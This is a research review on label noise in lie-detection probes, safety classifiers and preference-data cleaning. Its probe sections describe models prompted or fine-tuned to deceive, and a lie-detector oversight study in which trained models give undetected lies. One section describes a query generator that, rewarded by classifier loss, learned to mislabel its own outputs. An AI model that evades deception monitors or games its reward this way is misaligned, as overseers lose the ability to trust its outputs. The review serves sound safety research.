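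Some of the improvement may come from longer training. Each probe went through its data once, so a probe with four times as many examples also had four times as many updates.

Hollinsworth and colleagues also varied the number of sources while keeping the number of examples the same. With 6,000 examples, more sources sometimes helped, mostly compared with using only one. With 39,000, going from 14 sources to 28 changed average AUROC by at most 0.005. Pooling sources did almost no harm here, perhaps because they all follow the same definition of a falsehood.

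The experiment shows that a probe can keep learning from a very large, clean set. It doesn't show how much label noise the probe could have tolerated, because the paper reports no matching curve for the unfiltered candidates.

### One probe or several?

In the experiments in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, the meaning of the labels mattered much more than the topic of the training examples. Across 2,000 probes, the pair of prompts used in training explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, and the choice of data set explained 2.5%. The prompts determined the labels, since one told the model to be honest and the other told it to deceive. The data sets differed mainly in topic and sentence structure. Each contained about 200 facts, so the experiments don't test whether the amount of data matters.

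The study recommends matching probes to particular kinds of deception. The baseline probe had a mean AUROC of 0.689 over ten test sets, and the best single replacement had 0.721. Choosing the best of 16 specialised probes for each test set raised the mean to 0.797, but part of that gain comes from choosing after seeing the scores. The probe that scored best on one half of a test set also scored best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance.

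Ying and colleagues are more optimistic about a single probe. They tested probes on five kinds of truth, including empirical, logical and fictional truth. A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the other four, but these probes did poorly on sycophantic lies, in which the model changes its answer to agree with the user. A probe trained on the data set in which true statements count as lies scored about 0.28 on the five ordinary kinds. A score below 0.5 makes sense because the labels in that data set run the opposite way, and reversing the probe's scores would give 0.72.

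Yet one probe trained on all the domains together about matched the best individual probe on each. Labels that look contradictory don't have to confuse a probe if the model's activations contain a direction that fits all of them. Ying and colleagues tested this probe on new examples from the domains in its training data, so the result doesn't show that it would catch an unfamiliar kind of lie. They recommend training on data as diverse as possible, but warn that such data may still miss some kinds of deception.

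The two studies are compatible because the specialised probes were trained only on simple facts, not on such varied data. In the study that introduced those probes, new probes trained directly on examples from each test set reached an AUROC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten sets.

### Probes on models trained to make mistakes

The clearest evidence of what systematic label errors do to a probe comes from an older paper, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned language models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic errors when it contained Bob. In one task, the model had to decide whether one sentence implied or contradicted another. Bob's answer depended only on whether the second sentence contained a word such as "not" or "never", a shortcut that earlier researchers had found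 in human-written data.

The researchers trained probes on Alice's prompts, with correct labels, and tested them on Bob's. The best method recovered 89% of the AUROC gap between untruthful and truthful contexts, or 75% when trained only on easy questions and tested on hard ones. Even though the models had learned to give wrong answers, their activations still contained the right ones. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* found something similar in a model fine-tuned on a weaker model's mistakes.

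Mallen and colleagues also trained probes on Bob's prompts with Bob's wrong answers as labels, to define the lower end of the gap. These probes had an average AUROC of 0.53, close to chance, when scored against the correct answers to hard questions. On one arithmetic task they scored 0.26. Probes trained with correct labels on activations from the same kind of prompt scored about 0.86, so the labels account for nearly all of the difference. Real annotators' errors might do less damage. These models had been fine-tuned to produce Bob's answers, which probably made those answers unusually easy for a probe to find.

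The main experiments used up to 4,000 training examples per task and did not vary that number, so they cannot show whether the damage grows as wrong labels accumulate. Hollinsworth and colleagues varied the amount of data but not the noise rate. None of the probe experiments described here varied both.

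## When does more training data make a safety classifier worse?

In several experiments, adding training data made safety classifiers worse, though usually only on some tests. In the clearest case, the added examples were labeled under a different harm policy from the test's, so every label could have been correct under its own policy. Where a language model generated the added examples, wrong labels probably did some of the damage, but nobody has separated their effect from that of unrealistic text.

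### One request, two policies

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to write a fake bank text message that tricks people into revealing their passwords. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes the policy behind an early OpenAI moderation model. The policy covers sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment. The request fits none of these categories, so an annotator following the policy should label it acceptable. *Safety Through Reasoning* (Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien, 2025) lists the 22 categories in Aegis 2.0, a popular data set for training safety classifiers. One of them is "Fraud/Deception", so the same request is harmful under the Aegis 2.0 policy.

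Suppose a developer has 600 requests like this one, labelled "acceptable" under OpenAI's policy, and adds 400 labelled "harmful" under the Aegis policy. Most of the labels are still "acceptable". After another 400 Aegis examples, 57% are "harmful", and a classifier that fits them will change its answer to "harmful". Its score then drops on a test that follows OpenAI's policy and rises on an Aegis test, even though every label correctly follows the policy it came from.

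A classifier can also learn to recognise where an example came from. Markov and colleagues found that their model gave high hate scores to text containing "#", probably because many of its hateful examples came from academic collections of short tweets.

### Keywords and inherited labels

Annotators also make systematic errors even when they work under the same policy. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023) note in *Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility* that some annotators flag a post only if it contains an explicitly offensive word, while others flag milder abuse too. Even correct labels can teach a classifier to flag particular words in harmless text. One version of OpenAI's model flagged the phrase "all immigrants" on its own as hateful, possibly because 17 of the 21 training examples containing it were hateful.

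Other errors arise when annotators label a response based on the prompt. In one example from BeaverTails, a set of prompts and responses with safety labels, the user asks how to hack Amazon to get free books. The assistant replies that this can't be done legally, but the response is labeled "unsafe". If annotators often do this, a classifier trained on their labels will learn to flag refusals.

Researchers can create the same error when they convert data. In Anthropic's red-team data, people tried to provoke harmful answers and then rated their own success. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) calls these ratings subjective and noisy. Zhu and colleagues turned them into harm labels and gave each exchange the label of its whole conversation. As a result, they labeled an exchange "harmful" even though the assistant only asked what the user needed help with.

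### Audits of harm labels

Avinash, Pareek and Hada (2025), in *Protect*, pooled public and private data on toxicity, sexism, privacy and prompt injection, and reduced the labels to "Passed" or "Failed". They then used Gemini 2.5 Pro to recheck each label.

| | Text | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Samples | 48,218 | 17,004 |
| Changed from "Failed" to "Passed" | 9,738 | 2,104 |
| Changed from "Passed" to "Failed" | 341 | 1,353 |
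| Share of labels changed | 20.9% | 20.3% |

Nearly 97% of the changes to text labels removed what Gemini classified as a false alarm. The final text data contain 21,110 "Failed" labels. If the team applied every change, Gemini rejected about 32% of the original "Failed" labels and 2% of the original "Passed" ones. Random flips would affect both kinds at the same rate.

The team blames keyword-based labels, but some of the changes could instead reflect a difference in policy, because each source had its own definition of a violation. The team checked samples of Gemini's changes but reports no error rate for them. For images, it kept every original "Failed" label, which left the suspected false alarms in the training data.

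Zhu and colleagues audited 11 data sets with a program that flags a label if it conflicts with the labels of similar texts. It flagged 6.16% of labels on average, from 2.22% for obscenity in online comments to 15.11% for Anthropic's harmlessness data. People checked only some of the flagged labels. The harmlessness figure is high mainly because comparisons were split into separate examples, which probably also inflated Pan and colleagues' estimate for HH-RLHF. When Zhu and colleagues kept the pairs whole, the program flagged 5.4%. Like Cleanlab, the program can miss systematic errors.

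They also trained classifiers on the labels before and after correcting the flagged ones. On BeaverTails, accuracy rose from 88.4% to 92.1% when they tested each classifier on the same kind of labels it was trained on, but this comparison changes the test along with the training data. On examples where the original and corrected labels agreed, accuracy rose only from 91.6% to 92.1%, but this leaves out the disputed examples, where corrections should matter most. A better test used 2,000 online comments, with human workers rechecking the disputed ones. F1 for toxicity rose from 47.3 to 53.9, and because the training examples stayed the same, the gain came from the labels.

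An audit's overall error rate may not be enough to correct for label errors. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) compares automatic toxicity labels with reference labels to study how errors distort patterns in online discussions. The researchers measured the labellers' error rates on 2,000 examples and used them to correct the distorted patterns. For the pattern involving a comment's depth in its thread, the correction made the estimate worse in 47% of 113 cases. The correction should have worked if the errors had been independent of the comments' content and context. *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models* (2022) similarly warns that a model's robustness to artificial noise doesn't extend to human errors, which correlate with the text.

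### More data from one policy

Sreedhar and colleagues at NVIDIA trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to reason about whether a prompt or response is harmful before giving a verdict. They trained it on either Aegis 2.0 or WildGuardMix, which has its own list of harms. The table shows F1 scores on prompts.

| Training data | WildGuardMix test | Aegis 2.0 test |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix, 5,000 examples | 0.869 | 0.849 |
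| WildGuardMix, all | 0.882 | 0.838 |
| Aegis 2.0, 5,000 examples | 0.870 | 0.844 |
| Aegis 2.0, all | 0.834 | 0.857 |

Training on all the data from either source raised the score on that source's own test and lowered it on the other source's test. The drop from 0.870 to 0.834 is large compared with the variation in score between random samples of 5,000 WildGuardMix examples (a standard deviation of 0.002).

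Policy mismatch is the simplest explanation. The Aegis list includes categories such as profanity and unauthorised advice, which the WildGuardMix list lacks. Labelling errors shared by a source's training and test sets could produce the same pattern. The prompts also differ, with more attempts to trick the model in WildGuardMix. The trade-off didn't appear for responses, where the full Aegis set raised F1 on the Aegis test from 0.740 to 0.844 and left the WildGuardMix score almost unchanged.

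None of this shows up in an average over many tests. On WildGuardMix, the average F1 rose from 0.746 with 500 examples to 0.840 with 5,000, and was 0.841 with the full set, which Sreedhar and colleagues report as a plateau.

### Pooling nine data sets under one policy

*Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (Mo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) combined 32,460 examples from nine safety data sets and relabelled them all under one policy with 15 categories. Three language models agreed on both the verdict and the categories for 62% of the examples, and people decided the rest.

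They argue that one classifier struggles to learn such different kinds of harm, and they built a system that sends each conversation to specialised classifiers. On new examples from the same sources, the version with a 4-billion-parameter router scored 89.21% accuracy, against 89.17% for a single classifier of that size trained on the pooled data. So with consistent labels, pooling barely reduced accuracy on these sources. On two sources left out of training, the specialists scored 86.76% and the single classifier 83.13%. But another single classifier, based on Llama Guard, scored 84.77% and matched the specialists on F1 for unsafe content. The experiment doesn't include a classifier trained on the original, conflicting labels, so it doesn't show how much the relabelling helped.

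Another solution is to include the policy in the classifier's input. The request for a fake bank message then appears as two different examples, one for each policy, and the labels no longer conflict. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) trains and tests an image classifier under five policies this way, and notes that earlier classifiers mostly learned a single fixed policy. Including the policy probably isn't enough if training never varies it. Sreedhar and colleagues included a list of harms with every example but trained each model on only one list, and the trade-off between the two tests still appeared.

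### Public and synthetic data at OpenAI

Markov and colleagues trained their moderation model on three nested data sets and tested it on real traffic. They scored it by the area under the precision-recall curve, which measures how well a model ranks harmful text above harmless text and suits categories where harmful text is rare.

| Category | 90,000 public examples | Plus 69,000 synthetic | Plus 60,000 from real traffic |
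|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 0.417 | 0.551 | 0.843 |
| Self-harm | 0.063 | 0.086 | 0.621 |
| Graphic violence | 0.165 | 0.093 | 0.443 |

Adding the synthetic examples improved detection of hate but lowered the graphic violence score, averaged over three runs. Wrong labels probably didn't cause the decline. The researchers had written the examples from templates to show when a negative remark about a group is hateful, so the examples contained little about gore. With a training method that reduces the differences between data sources, adding the same examples raised the graphic violence score from 0.453 to 0.507.

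The paper reports two further cases but gives no numbers for how much performance fell. The team generated twice as many examples as it had already labelled, and labelled each one according to what the prompt had asked for. Adding these examples made the model worse, which the team attributes to noise. The paper also warns that academic data may hurt once a developer has enough properly labelled examples, and mentions differences in policy and type of text.

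Both cases fit the earlier calculation with expert and crowdworker ratings, in which biased data helped a team with few good ratings and harmed a team with many. Markov and colleagues point out that studies reporting benefits from synthetic data mostly started with very few labels. However, OpenAI still trained its September 2024 model on both public data and real traffic, according to its *omni moderation information for developers*.

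### A million generated queries

In *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training*, Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues (2025) trained a small classifier at Apple on up to a million queries, half of them unsafe, that language models had written. The table shows F1 on three tests.

| Generated queries added | ToxicChat | WildGuard | OpenAI moderation |
|---|---|---|---|
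| None | 0.492 | 0.829 | 0.632 |
| 100,000 | 0.589 | 0.776 | 0.627 |
| 200,000 | 0.581 | 0.813 | 0.650 |
| 500,000 | 0.560 | 0.796 | 0.661 |
| 1 million | 0.554 | 0.855 | 0.647 |

On ToxicChat, which contains real users' queries, the score peaked at 100,000 and then fell at each larger size, though it stayed above the score without generated data. This mild decline may be noise, because the paper gives only one result for each size and the WildGuard scores vary by about as much.

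The classifier may also have learned a shortcut. An uncensored model wrote the unsafe queries and a censored one wrote the safe ones, so the writer's style predicted the label. The preference pairs that always favoured GPT-4o had the same problem. The proportion of unsafe queries was also unrealistic, since Markov and colleagues found undesired content in only 3.4% of a random sample of OpenAI's traffic.

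Ilin and colleagues then kept only the generated queries that closely resembled real ToxicChat examples. Training on this subset raised F1 on ToxicChat to 0.77, from 0.55 with all one million queries. The filtered data was clearly better, but the filter selected for resemblance and did not check whether the labels were correct.

*SafeLens* (Nahin, Askari and colleagues, 2026) also reports that a video safety classifier trained on 48,000 examples beat classifiers trained on far more data. Those examples were 2.4% of a collection of two million with mostly automatic labels. That figure exaggerates how selective the filtering was, because only about 121,000 of the two million were public, and the filter kept roughly 40% of those. The system also used a different design and added written reasoning to the training data, so its better performance can't be attributed to cleaner labels alone.

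### Rewarding a generator for difficulty

Ilin and colleagues also tried to generate especially hard examples. They asked a language model for either a safe or an unsafe query, labeled the query with the type they had requested, and rewarded the model according to the classifier's loss. This loss is −ln(p), where p is the probability the classifier gives to that label.

This reward favours wrong labels. If the classifier rates a query as equally likely to be safe or unsafe, p is 0.5 and the reward is 0.69. If the generator writes an obviously unsafe query when asked for a safe one, p might be 0.01, and the reward is 4.6. The generator learned to produce unsafe queries when asked for safe ones, and vice versa. One of its "safe" queries asked for a way to manipulate people into believing that something was happening.

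| Training data | F1 on ToxicChat | Area under precision-recall curve |
|---|---|---|
| Three cleaned public data sets | 0.686 | 0.737 |
| With queries from a generator fine-tuned on hard examples | 0.572 | 0.783 |
| With queries from a generator rewarded for difficulty | 0.566 | 0.776 |
| With queries after a second round of rewards | 0.470 | 0.694 |

F1 fell most before the rewards began, even though the model's ranking of queries improved. The classifier had probably started flagging too many or too few queries, which a new cut-off might have fixed. Only the second round of rewards clearly made the ranking worse as well. Mislabelled queries are a likely cause, but the team didn't test this by retraining on the same queries with correct labels. It is also unclear whether each stage kept the queries generated earlier, so this may not strictly be a case of added data making a classifier worse.

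In an earlier cleaning step, the team removed public examples whose loss stayed high during training. This raised F1 from 0.492 to 0.589 on ToxicChat and from 0.829 to 0.867 on WildGuard, though the ranking measure fell slightly on ToxicChat, from 0.442 to 0.434. The paper doesn't report whether the same cleaning would have repaired the damage from the rewarded generator.

### Repeating difficult examples

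Sreedhar and colleagues instead looked for difficult examples in existing data. They had a trained classifier judge each WildGuardMix example four times, and for 85% of the examples all four judgments matched the label. They counted an example as difficult if two or three judgments matched. This excluded examples where the classifier nearly always disagreed with the label, since the label itself may be wrong in those cases.

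Adding extra copies of the difficult examples and training again raised average F1 by about 0.5%. The researchers didn't test repeating the same number of random examples, so part of the gain may come from the additional training. Reinforcement learning on the difficult examples improved one test by 1% but lowered the others by 1–2%, for an average drop of 1.1%. Both methods reused examples the model already had, so neither result shows the effect of more data. The researchers don't attribute the drop to wrong labels.

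Hard examples seem more useful when people label them. In another experiment, Markov and colleagues repeatedly added about 2,000 examples from real traffic, choosing some at random, some that the model classified as harmful and some that it classified with low confidence. After three rounds, the model had improved more in every category than one trained on random additions. Difficulty was only part of the reason, because about 40% of the examples chosen this way contained undesired content, compared with 3.4% of the random ones.

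## Does filtering or relabelling recover the loss?

Cleaning preference data can recover much of the lost performance, but many cleaning methods produce worse models than the original labels do. The result depends largely on whether the filter makes different mistakes from the annotators. Flipping suspect labels can recover more than removing them, but it requires a more accurate filter.

### Thirteen methods on four data sets

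Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, compared 13 cleaning methods under one protocol, PrefCleanBench. Eight of the methods use one of the tests below to find suspect pairs, then remove them or flip their labels.

| Test | Which pairs count as suspect |
|---|---|
| Single judge | GPT-4o scores the rejected response higher |
| Reward gap | The 10–40% of pairs with the lowest preference strength, averaged over eight reward models trained on the same data |
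| Majority vote | More than half of six public reward models score the rejected response higher |
| Unanimous vote | All six score it higher |

The other five methods use rules of thumb, such as keeping only the 6,000 most complex prompts. Yeh and Li trained Llama 3 8B with DPO on each cleaned data set. They then scored each model's responses with a reward model that had not been used in the cleaning.

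| Cleaning | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Single judge, remove | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| Single judge, flip | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |
| Reward gap, remove | 6.33 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 |
| Reward gap, flip | 5.25 | 4.11 | 6.13 | 5.21 |
| Majority vote, remove | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Majority vote, flip | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |

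Removing pairs by majority vote gave the highest score on all four data sets. No other method beat the uncleaned data on all four. Across the 13 methods, cleaning raised the score in only 22 of the 52 combinations of method and data set.

Even the majority vote didn't always work best. Yeh and Li also had GPT-4o compare responses from models trained on cleaned and uncleaned data, and the majority vote did best only on HelpSteer2. This comparison counts ties as successes, so a model that cleaning didn't improve would still score above 50%. They then tested removal by majority vote with eight training algorithms and five starting models. It beat no cleaning in 30 of 32 combinations of algorithm and data set, and in 15 of 20 combinations of starting model and data set. In the worst case, the CPO algorithm on HelpSteer2, the score fell from 6.92 to 4.31.

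The scores may also overstate how well the majority vote works. Yeh and Li chose the six voting models from the top of the RewardBench leaderboard. According to Liu and colleagues, 16 of the top 20 models on that leaderboard share a base model or use very similar training data. The reward model that scored the results is also public, so its scores may partly reflect agreement with the voting models' preferences.

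Cleaning helped least on UltraFeedback. When Yeh and Li removed 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of its pairs by reward gap, the score fell with each larger cut, from 3.99 to 3.73. Pan and colleagues estimated a noise rate of only about 6% for this data set. If that is roughly right, most of the pairs removed in the 40% cut must have been correctly labelled.

### Why flipping needs a more accurate filter

Five of the tests in PrefCleanBench have one version that removes suspect pairs and another that flips their labels. Removal scored higher in 16 of 20 comparisons. To find out why, Yeh and Li read 50 HelpSteer2 pairs that the majority vote had flagged. Many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request for product descriptions without any product data. Flipping the label can't fix such a pair, and some of the flagged labels were already correct.

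Flipping a small group of suspect labels in a large, otherwise clean data set beats removing them only if more than three quarters of them are wrong. The signal from n labels with flip rate ε grows with n(1 − 2ε), while the random noise grows with √n. Adding a small group of pairs therefore helps only if the group's factor (1 − 2ε) is more than half that of the rest. If the rest is clean, the group's error rate after flipping must be below 25%. This assumes that the remaining errors are random and that every pair counts equally.

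Filters often reject correct labels along with wrong ones. *PADMÉ* (2026), which generates preference pairs for testing AI judges, had three people check a sample of its labels. An AI filter had rejected 36 of the sampled pairs, but the human majority agreed with the original label on 14 of them. Removing all 36 would discard 14 right labels along with 22 wrong ones. Flipping the labels instead would correct the 22 but make the other 14 wrong, an error rate of 39% among the flipped pairs.

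Systematic errors can be easier to flip accurately because they are concentrated in a recognisable group. In the earlier example, annotators mislabelled 70% of the tempting pairs, in which the worse answer looks better. A team that discovers this can flip every label in the group without judging pairs individually, and 70% of the labels will then be right. Removing the group would also remove the errors, but the model would see no examples in which a short right answer beats a long wrong one.

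Random flips can't be corrected as a group, because the wrong labels have no feature in common. If every label has a 20% chance of being wrong, flipping the labels of all pairs that share a feature makes about 80% of them wrong. The filter has to identify the better answer in each pair separately, which it can do when one answer is clearly better but not when the two are close.

### Human guidance in Skywork's pipeline

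The best results from flipping come from the pipeline behind Skywork-Reward-V2. In its first stage, human annotators carefully label a set of "gold" pairs. Language models label many more, and the team trains a reward model on these. The team then finds the gold pairs the reward model gets wrong and retrieves similar pairs from the unchecked pool. Language models label the retrieved pairs, with similar gold pairs in the prompt as examples. Eight rounds of this produced about a million pairs.

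The second stage needs no further human work. The team trains another reward model only on human-verified pairs. It keeps an unchecked pair if the label matches the prediction of this model and that of either the best first-stage reward model or a group of language models. The whole process kept 26 million of 40 million pairs. A reward model with 8 billion parameters trained on the kept pairs averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks. Adding discarded pairs with their labels flipped raised the average to 88.6.

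Liu and colleagues tested the parts of the pipeline in the first round. Filtering by language models alone raised the average by 0.1 points over the seed model, which could easily be chance, while filtering by people raised it by 2.3 points.

But the gain from human annotation depended on the information and tools annotators had. In a separate test, annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses improved the seed model by 0.4 points. That gain may not be real, because reward models trained on the three batches of pairs before this annotation already differed by up to 0.6 points. The gain was 1.1 points when annotators also had notes on the task and on what a good answer needs, and 3.2 points with the full verification protocol, which adds search engines and language models as tools.

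Human guidance also determined whether flipping labels worked. The table shows average scores after eight rounds of the first stage. A model trained on the original labels scored 72.2 at that point.

| | Suspect pairs removed | Suspect pairs added back, flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Without human guidance | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| With human guidance | 79.0 | 83.0 |

The accuracy of the flips probably explains the difference. When the team filtered with two of its older reward models, people agreed with 71% of the labels the filter kept and 60% of those it flipped. That gives factors of 0.42 and 0.20, so by the calculation above flipping should have almost no effect. With the two reward models from the human-guided pipeline, people agreed with 86% of the kept labels and 92% of the flipped ones.

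The flipped pairs seem to have corrected a bias towards style. RM-Bench, one of the seven benchmarks, has an easy condition, where the right answer has the more elaborate style, and a hard condition, where the wrong answer does. Adding the flipped pairs raised the score from 97.0 to 97.6 in the easy condition and from 86.5 to 93.5 in the hard one. The easy score had little room to rise, but the gain in the hard condition is what one would expect if many discarded labels had favoured style over substance.

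All this took fewer than 20 annotators about nine months. They labelled 2,000–3,000 pairs a week at an estimated $0.10–0.70 each.

### A filter that shares the annotators' bias

A filter can lower the overall noise rate and still make a systematic error worse. Of 1,000 pairs from the earlier example, 800 are ordinary and 200 are tempting. Annotators mislabel 80 of the ordinary pairs and 140 of the tempting ones. Suppose a filter picks the better answer in every ordinary pair but, like most of the annotators, picks the worse answer in every tempting pair. It flags the 80 wrong labels on ordinary pairs and the 60 correct labels on tempting ones.

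| | Wrong labels overall | Wrong labels on tempting pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Original data | 22% | 70% |
| Suspect pairs removed | 16% | 100% |
| Suspect pairs flipped | 20% | 100% |

Filtering and relabelling both make the data look cleaner, but they remove the only evidence against the bias. Filters trained on the noisy labels, such as the reward-gap test, are especially likely to do this.

A small set of trusted labels can reveal when most labels on tempting pairs are wrong. If a fifth of all pairs are tempting, a random sample of 250 will contain about 50 of them. If careful checking finds 35 of those 50 labels wrong, the true error rate on tempting pairs is probably between 57% and 83%. Checking the sample would cost $25–175 at the Skywork team's prices.

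The trusted set must include pairs where the bias leads to the wrong answer, such as the short-answer pairs that Min and colleagues used to find length-biased labels. If the better response in the set were usually the longer one, the biased labels would look helpful.

### Why more judges add little

Voting among several judges helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine language models from seven families on questions about whether one sentence follows from another. Each question had labels from 100 people, and the majority label served as the right answer. If k judges' errors have an average correlation of φ, the panel is worth about

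k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 votes. Even an unlimited number of similar judges would be worth only about 2.6.

The panel of nine judges was right on 72.0% of the questions, while its best member alone was right on 71.8%. Nine independent judges of the same quality would have reached about 94%. Better ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of that gap, even when Kohli gave them access to the right answers. The panel was unanimous on 319 of the 1,000 questions in the main test, but wrong on 9% of those. On two other data sets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. On a test with preference pairs, the nine judges were equivalent to 2.0 independent votes.

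These results cast doubt on Yeh and Li's explanation that the majority vote won because its judges were diverse. They compared the committee with GPT-4o and with reward models trained on the noisy data, but not with the committee's best member, which might have done just as well. Consensus filtering of step labels is more likely to combine independent judgments, because Monte Carlo estimation and an AI judge tend to fail for different reasons.

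### Hard examples and minority views

Filters may also discard pairs that are correctly labelled but hard. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, argue that developers should discard many of these anyway. They trained models with DPO on half of a data set and measured each model's loss on the other half. They repeated this with different splits, then trained new models on the easiest half of the pairs, meaning those with the lowest average loss. The table shows win rates on two chatbot tests after training on UltraFeedback.

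| Training data | Mistral 7B, AlpacaEval 2 | Mistral 7B, Arena-Hard | Llama 3 8B, AlpacaEval 2 | Llama 3 8B, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 12.5% | 10.4% | 15.5% | 15.9% |
| All pairs, suspect labels flipped | 13.1% | 10.9% | 15.9% | 16.2% |
| Easiest half | 28.9% | 17.0% | 25.3% | 24.1% |

This is a decline in the strict sense. A badly chosen learning rate probably isn't the cause, because in an earlier version of the comparison, with four models, the researchers tuned the rate for the full data and reused it for the easy half. But they had picked out the harmful pairs, as in Goodfire's filtering experiment, so typical pairs might do no harm.

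Gao and colleagues believe that the hard pairs are too difficult for the model and mostly labelled correctly. Their evidence is that performance did not recover when they flipped the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs in another data set. This makes it unlikely that most of those labels were wrong. But performance could also have failed to recover if a third were wrong, because flipping every label would then have left two thirds wrong. The data set is also known for its high quality, so the test is weak evidence about UltraFeedback.

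Varying the model's size gives better evidence for their view. The best share of the data to keep rose from 64% for a model with 3 billion parameters to 81% for one with 14 billion. If the hardest pairs were simply mislabelled, a larger model should benefit from them no more than a small one. A developer who filters data for a small model may therefore discard pairs that a larger one could learn from.

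Selecting easy pairs doesn't protect against systematic errors, because the mislabelled pairs will be easy for a model that has learned the bias. Gao and colleagues report that their method tends to favour longer responses, possibly because of a bias in the data. Length doesn't explain the whole improvement, since Mistral's win rate still rose from 15.1% to 27.1% on a version of AlpacaEval 2 that adjusts for length.

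Voting can also erase a minority's judgment. If 30% of people consider a certain kind of joke harmful, a single annotator will label it harmful 30% of the time, a majority of three 22% of the time, and a majority of nine only 10%. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites earlier work showing that majority votes can under-represent some social groups.

*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) studied posts on the border between hateful and merely offensive. Its results suggest that training on majority labels makes a model overconfident on posts people disagree about. The researchers suspect the same happens in reward models and safety classifiers, but they haven't tested this. With only three annotators per post, they also couldn't tell a minority view from a misreading.

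### How to divide a labelling budget

A team could buy fewer but better labels instead of repairing cheap ones. Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, measured this trade-off on questions with two possible answers. They set a notional price of $1 for a good label and $0.10 for a weak label from a small language model. They trained Llama 3 8B on the weak labels and then on the good ones, and looked for the best mix at each budget.

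Buying only weak labels worked best with budgets up to $64, a mixture of weak and good labels worked best at $256–512, and buying only good labels worked best from about $1,024. In the table's averages over three of the tasks, a few weak labels still helped at $1,025.

| Budget | Best share of weak labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| $17 | 100% | 60% |
| $65 | 100% | 70% |
| $257 | 90% | 77% |
| $1,025 | 30% | 82% |
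| $4,097 | 0% | 87% |

At $257, the best mixture contains about 1,200 weak labels and 135 good ones, so the money is split almost evenly. Larger models needed fewer good labels. On a test of general knowledge, 256–1,024 good labels drew out most of a 70-billion-parameter model's knowledge, but did not reliably do so for the 8-billion-parameter one. Mallen and Belrose used a small model's mistakes, which may be harder for a larger model to copy than a human preference for long answers. Good labels might therefore become worthwhile at a lower budget when the weak ones have a bias like that preference.

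A team that has both kinds of label can also combine them better than by pooling them. Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, train on a few human labels and many machine labels. The best weight on the human labels depends on how biased the machine labels are. With unlimited machine labels, it is

B² / (B² + S/n),

where B is the bias, n is the number of human labels and S is the random variation in a human label that the machine label can't predict.

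In the earlier example with 100 expert ratings and a crowdworker bias of 0.2, S is 1 and the best weight on the experts is 80%. This gives a mean squared error of 0.008, compared with 0.010 for the experts alone and 0.040 for a plain average with unlimited crowdworker ratings. With only 10 expert ratings, the best weight on the experts falls to 29%. To set the weight, the team has to know the bias, which Frankel and colleagues estimate during training by comparing human and machine labels on the same examples.

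### Sending suspect responses to trusted reviewers

Another way to save money is to have trusted reviewers check only the responses that look suspicious. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues at FAR.AI (2026) tested this in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, using a probe to flag possible lies. A simulated cheap labeller judged everything else and preferred an unflagged lie to the truth about 73% of the time, a strong systematic error.

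When the probe caught 99% of lies in the training data, 34% of the responses from a trained Llama model with 1 billion parameters were undetected lies, compared with 14% for one with 405 billion. Rejecting every flagged response worked about as well as sending it to a reviewer. With probes that caught at least 90% of lies, roughly 10–20% of responses were undetected lies under both methods.

The main problem was false alarms. Hollinsworth and colleagues set probes to catch 90% of lies and compared those trained on the same kind of data as the preference pairs with those trained on other data.

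| Models | Honest responses flagged, same kind of data | Honest responses flagged, other data |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.3% | 3.7–14% |
| Qwen | 1.9% | 43–67% |

False alarms would matter even more in ordinary preference data. Every pair in the experiment contained one lie, so even a perfect probe would have flagged nearly half of all responses for review. If only 2% of responses were lies, the better Qwen probe would flag about 4% of all responses, while a probe with a 43% false alarm rate would flag 44%.

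## Do noise-robust losses and confidence weighting work when errors are systematic?

Noise-robust losses leave the labels as they are and change how training uses them. They work well against random flips, but most can't undo a systematic error, and one well-known correction makes it worse. Giving doubtful labels less weight helps if developers know how biased those labels are. A model's own confidence is a poor substitute for that knowledge, because a model that has learned a bias will assign high confidence to labels that share it.

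### Undoing random flips

In reward modelling and DPO, the training loss is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gives to the recorded choice. If response A is better, developers want to minimise L(A), the loss when the label is A. But with a flip rate of ε, they minimise (1 − ε)L(A) + εL(B) on average, where L(B) is the loss when the label is B.

Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, removed this distortion from ordinary classification by replacing L with a corrected loss C. The corrected loss has to average out to the clean one whichever response is better:

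(1 − ε)C(A) + εC(B) = L(A)

εC(A) + (1 − ε)C(B) = L(B)

Multiplying the first equation by (1 − ε) and the second by ε, then subtracting, gives

C(A) = ((1 − ε)L(A) − εL(B)) / (1 − 2ε),

and C(B) is the same with A and B exchanged. At ε = 0.2, each label counts 1.33 times for the recorded response and −0.33 times for the other. If 80 of 100 labels are right, the right response gets a total weight of 80 × 1.33 − 20 × 0.33 = 100, and the wrong one gets zero. On average, the model trains as if every label were right.

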